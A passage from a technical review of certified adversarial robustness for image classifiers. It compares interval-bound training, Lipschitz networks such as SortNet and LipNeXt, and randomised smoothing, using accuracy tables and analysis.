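| ℓ∞-distance network, 2021 | 60.33 (50.94) | 56.80 (33.30) |
| ℓ∞-distance network, improved training | 60.61 (54.12) | 54.30 (40.06) |
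| SortNet | 65.96 (56.67) | 54.84 (40.39) |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 (64.41) | 54.28 (35.41) |

At 8/255, SortNet matches MTL-IBP's clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is five points higher. Its accuracy under attack is 41.50%, about a point below that of the EDAC-trained CNN7, whose clean accuracy is 24 points higher. A network trained and certified without interval bounds can therefore fall as far below adversarial training in clean accuracy as one trained with MTL-IBP.

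The cause may be different, however. SortNet has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, which is a serious handicap on photographs. The results at 2/255 suggest that this matters. SortNet's clean accuracy is already 13 points below MTL-IBP's at that radius, and it falls by only 11 points at the larger radius, while MTL-IBP's falls by 25. Zhang and colleagues leave a convolutional version to future work. Without an unconstrained network of similar design for comparison, nobody can say how much of SortNet's loss comes from the certificate.

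### Larger networks and generated images

Lipschitz networks have improved most under the ℓ2 norm, where orthogonal layers keep the bound tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. Each block multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one pixel to mix neighbouring positions, and takes the absolute value of some outputs. LipNeXt uses shifts because a convolution applied to one channel at a time can preserve distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1.

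The table gives their CIFAR-10 results and those they cite for BRONet, a 2025 network. The last three columns show certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (%) | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
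| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Adding generated images raised certified accuracy at that radius by about 12 points and clean accuracy by three to six for both designs. So a shortage of training images accounts for part of the lost accuracy in these networks. Differences of a point or less between designs mean little, especially since Le and Cao found no confidence intervals in the eleven papers on certified robustness they surveyed.

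An ℓ2 guarantee also covers some per-pixel perturbations. If each of an image's 3,072 coordinates changes by at most r, the Euclidean distance is at most r√3,072, or about 55r. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 therefore covers every per-pixel perturbation up to 1.95/255, just short of the usual 2/255. By this conversion, the largest LipNeXt certifies at least 55.8% of test images at 1.95/255. Plain IBP certifies 56.0% at 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 25 points lower.

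The comparison is not a fair test of the two certificates, because LipNeXt has about 30 times as many parameters as CNN7 and was trained on generated images. Without those images, its 64-million-parameter version has 81.5% clean accuracy and certifies at least 45.9%, while the tuned SABR network of Kaulen and colleagues has 82.0% and certifies 64.1%. The conversion also understates what LipNeXt could certify with a method designed for per-pixel changes. At 8/255, the conversion would need an ℓ2 radius of 443/255, far beyond the radii in the table.

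Clean accuracy still falls as the target radius grows, even without interval bounds. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained their two-billion-parameter network separately for two ℓ2 radii. It reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255, compared with 41.0% and 22.4% for a radius of 1.

Larger networks had higher clean and certified accuracy even at the larger radius. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers also raised both. Enlarging CNN7 helped much less under plain IBP training.

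### How loose the certificate is

Lipschitz certificates can also be loose. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a fully connected ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 (36/255). The network had 57.74% clean accuracy. In exact arithmetic, the certificate proved 46.1% of the network's predictions robust, whether or not they were correct, and attacks changed at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither proved robust nor shown to be vulnerable.

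Murray also varied the width of networks for HIGGS, a physics task with 28 input features and two classes. The share of certified predictions stayed near 82.5% from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer. The widest network certified 82.9% of its predictions but got only 71.9% right, so many of its errors were provably stable. The certificate's conservatism is clearly separate from the classifier's accuracy here. The experiment had no unconstrained network for comparison, so it does not show whether the Lipschitz constraint caused the errors.

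### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no constraint on the network's weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and q the highest probability of any other class. The prediction then stays the same for every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

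R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula is itself a Lipschitz certificate. For any network, moving the image by a distance s can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most s/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(q) by at most s/σ. The two values can't meet before s = R, so the prediction can't change within that distance. With two classes and p = 0.9, a noise level of σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.32. Doubling the noise would double the radius if p stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify.

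Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, measured this loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the classifier certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

Removing the noise before classification recovers much of the lost accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramer and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model to denoise each copy before passing it to a strong pretrained classifier. They reached about 83% clean and 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and about 77% and 54% at a radius of 1. Some of the improvement over the 2019 results comes from the larger models and extra training data.

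Smoothing's guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty, and certifying one image can take 100,000 noisy copies of it. They also extend poorly to per-pixel (ℓ∞) perturbations. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond a radius of order 1/√d for an input with d dimensions. Smoothing therefore cannot directly test the loss of accuracy at 8/255.

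### Losses shared by all certificates

Clean accuracy falls as the radius grows for all three kinds of certificate. A larger radius requires the correct class to keep its lead throughout a larger region, and each certificate may not cover all the robustness the classifier has. Lipschitz networks need a large margin relative to a global limit on steepness, while smoothing needs the class to remain recognisable under noise. How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the model and the training data, as the gains from generated images and denoising show.

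Other difficulties are specific to interval bounds. Orthogonal layers can mix positive and negative weights without loosening an ℓ2 certificate, even when many are stacked. Switching neurons off just to give them zero-width intervals brings no benefit under Lipschitz certificates or smoothing. However, per-pixel Lipschitz networks have their own restrictions, and their sparse gradients make them hard to train.

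Two experiments would make the comparison fairer. Training CNN7 with MTL-IBP on the same generated images as LipNeXt would show how much of LipNeXt's advantage comes from data. Comparing a convolutional SortNet with an unconstrained network of matching size would show whether a per-pixel certificate at 8/255 still lowers clean accuracy by more than 20 points when neither interval bounds nor a lack of convolutions can explain the loss.
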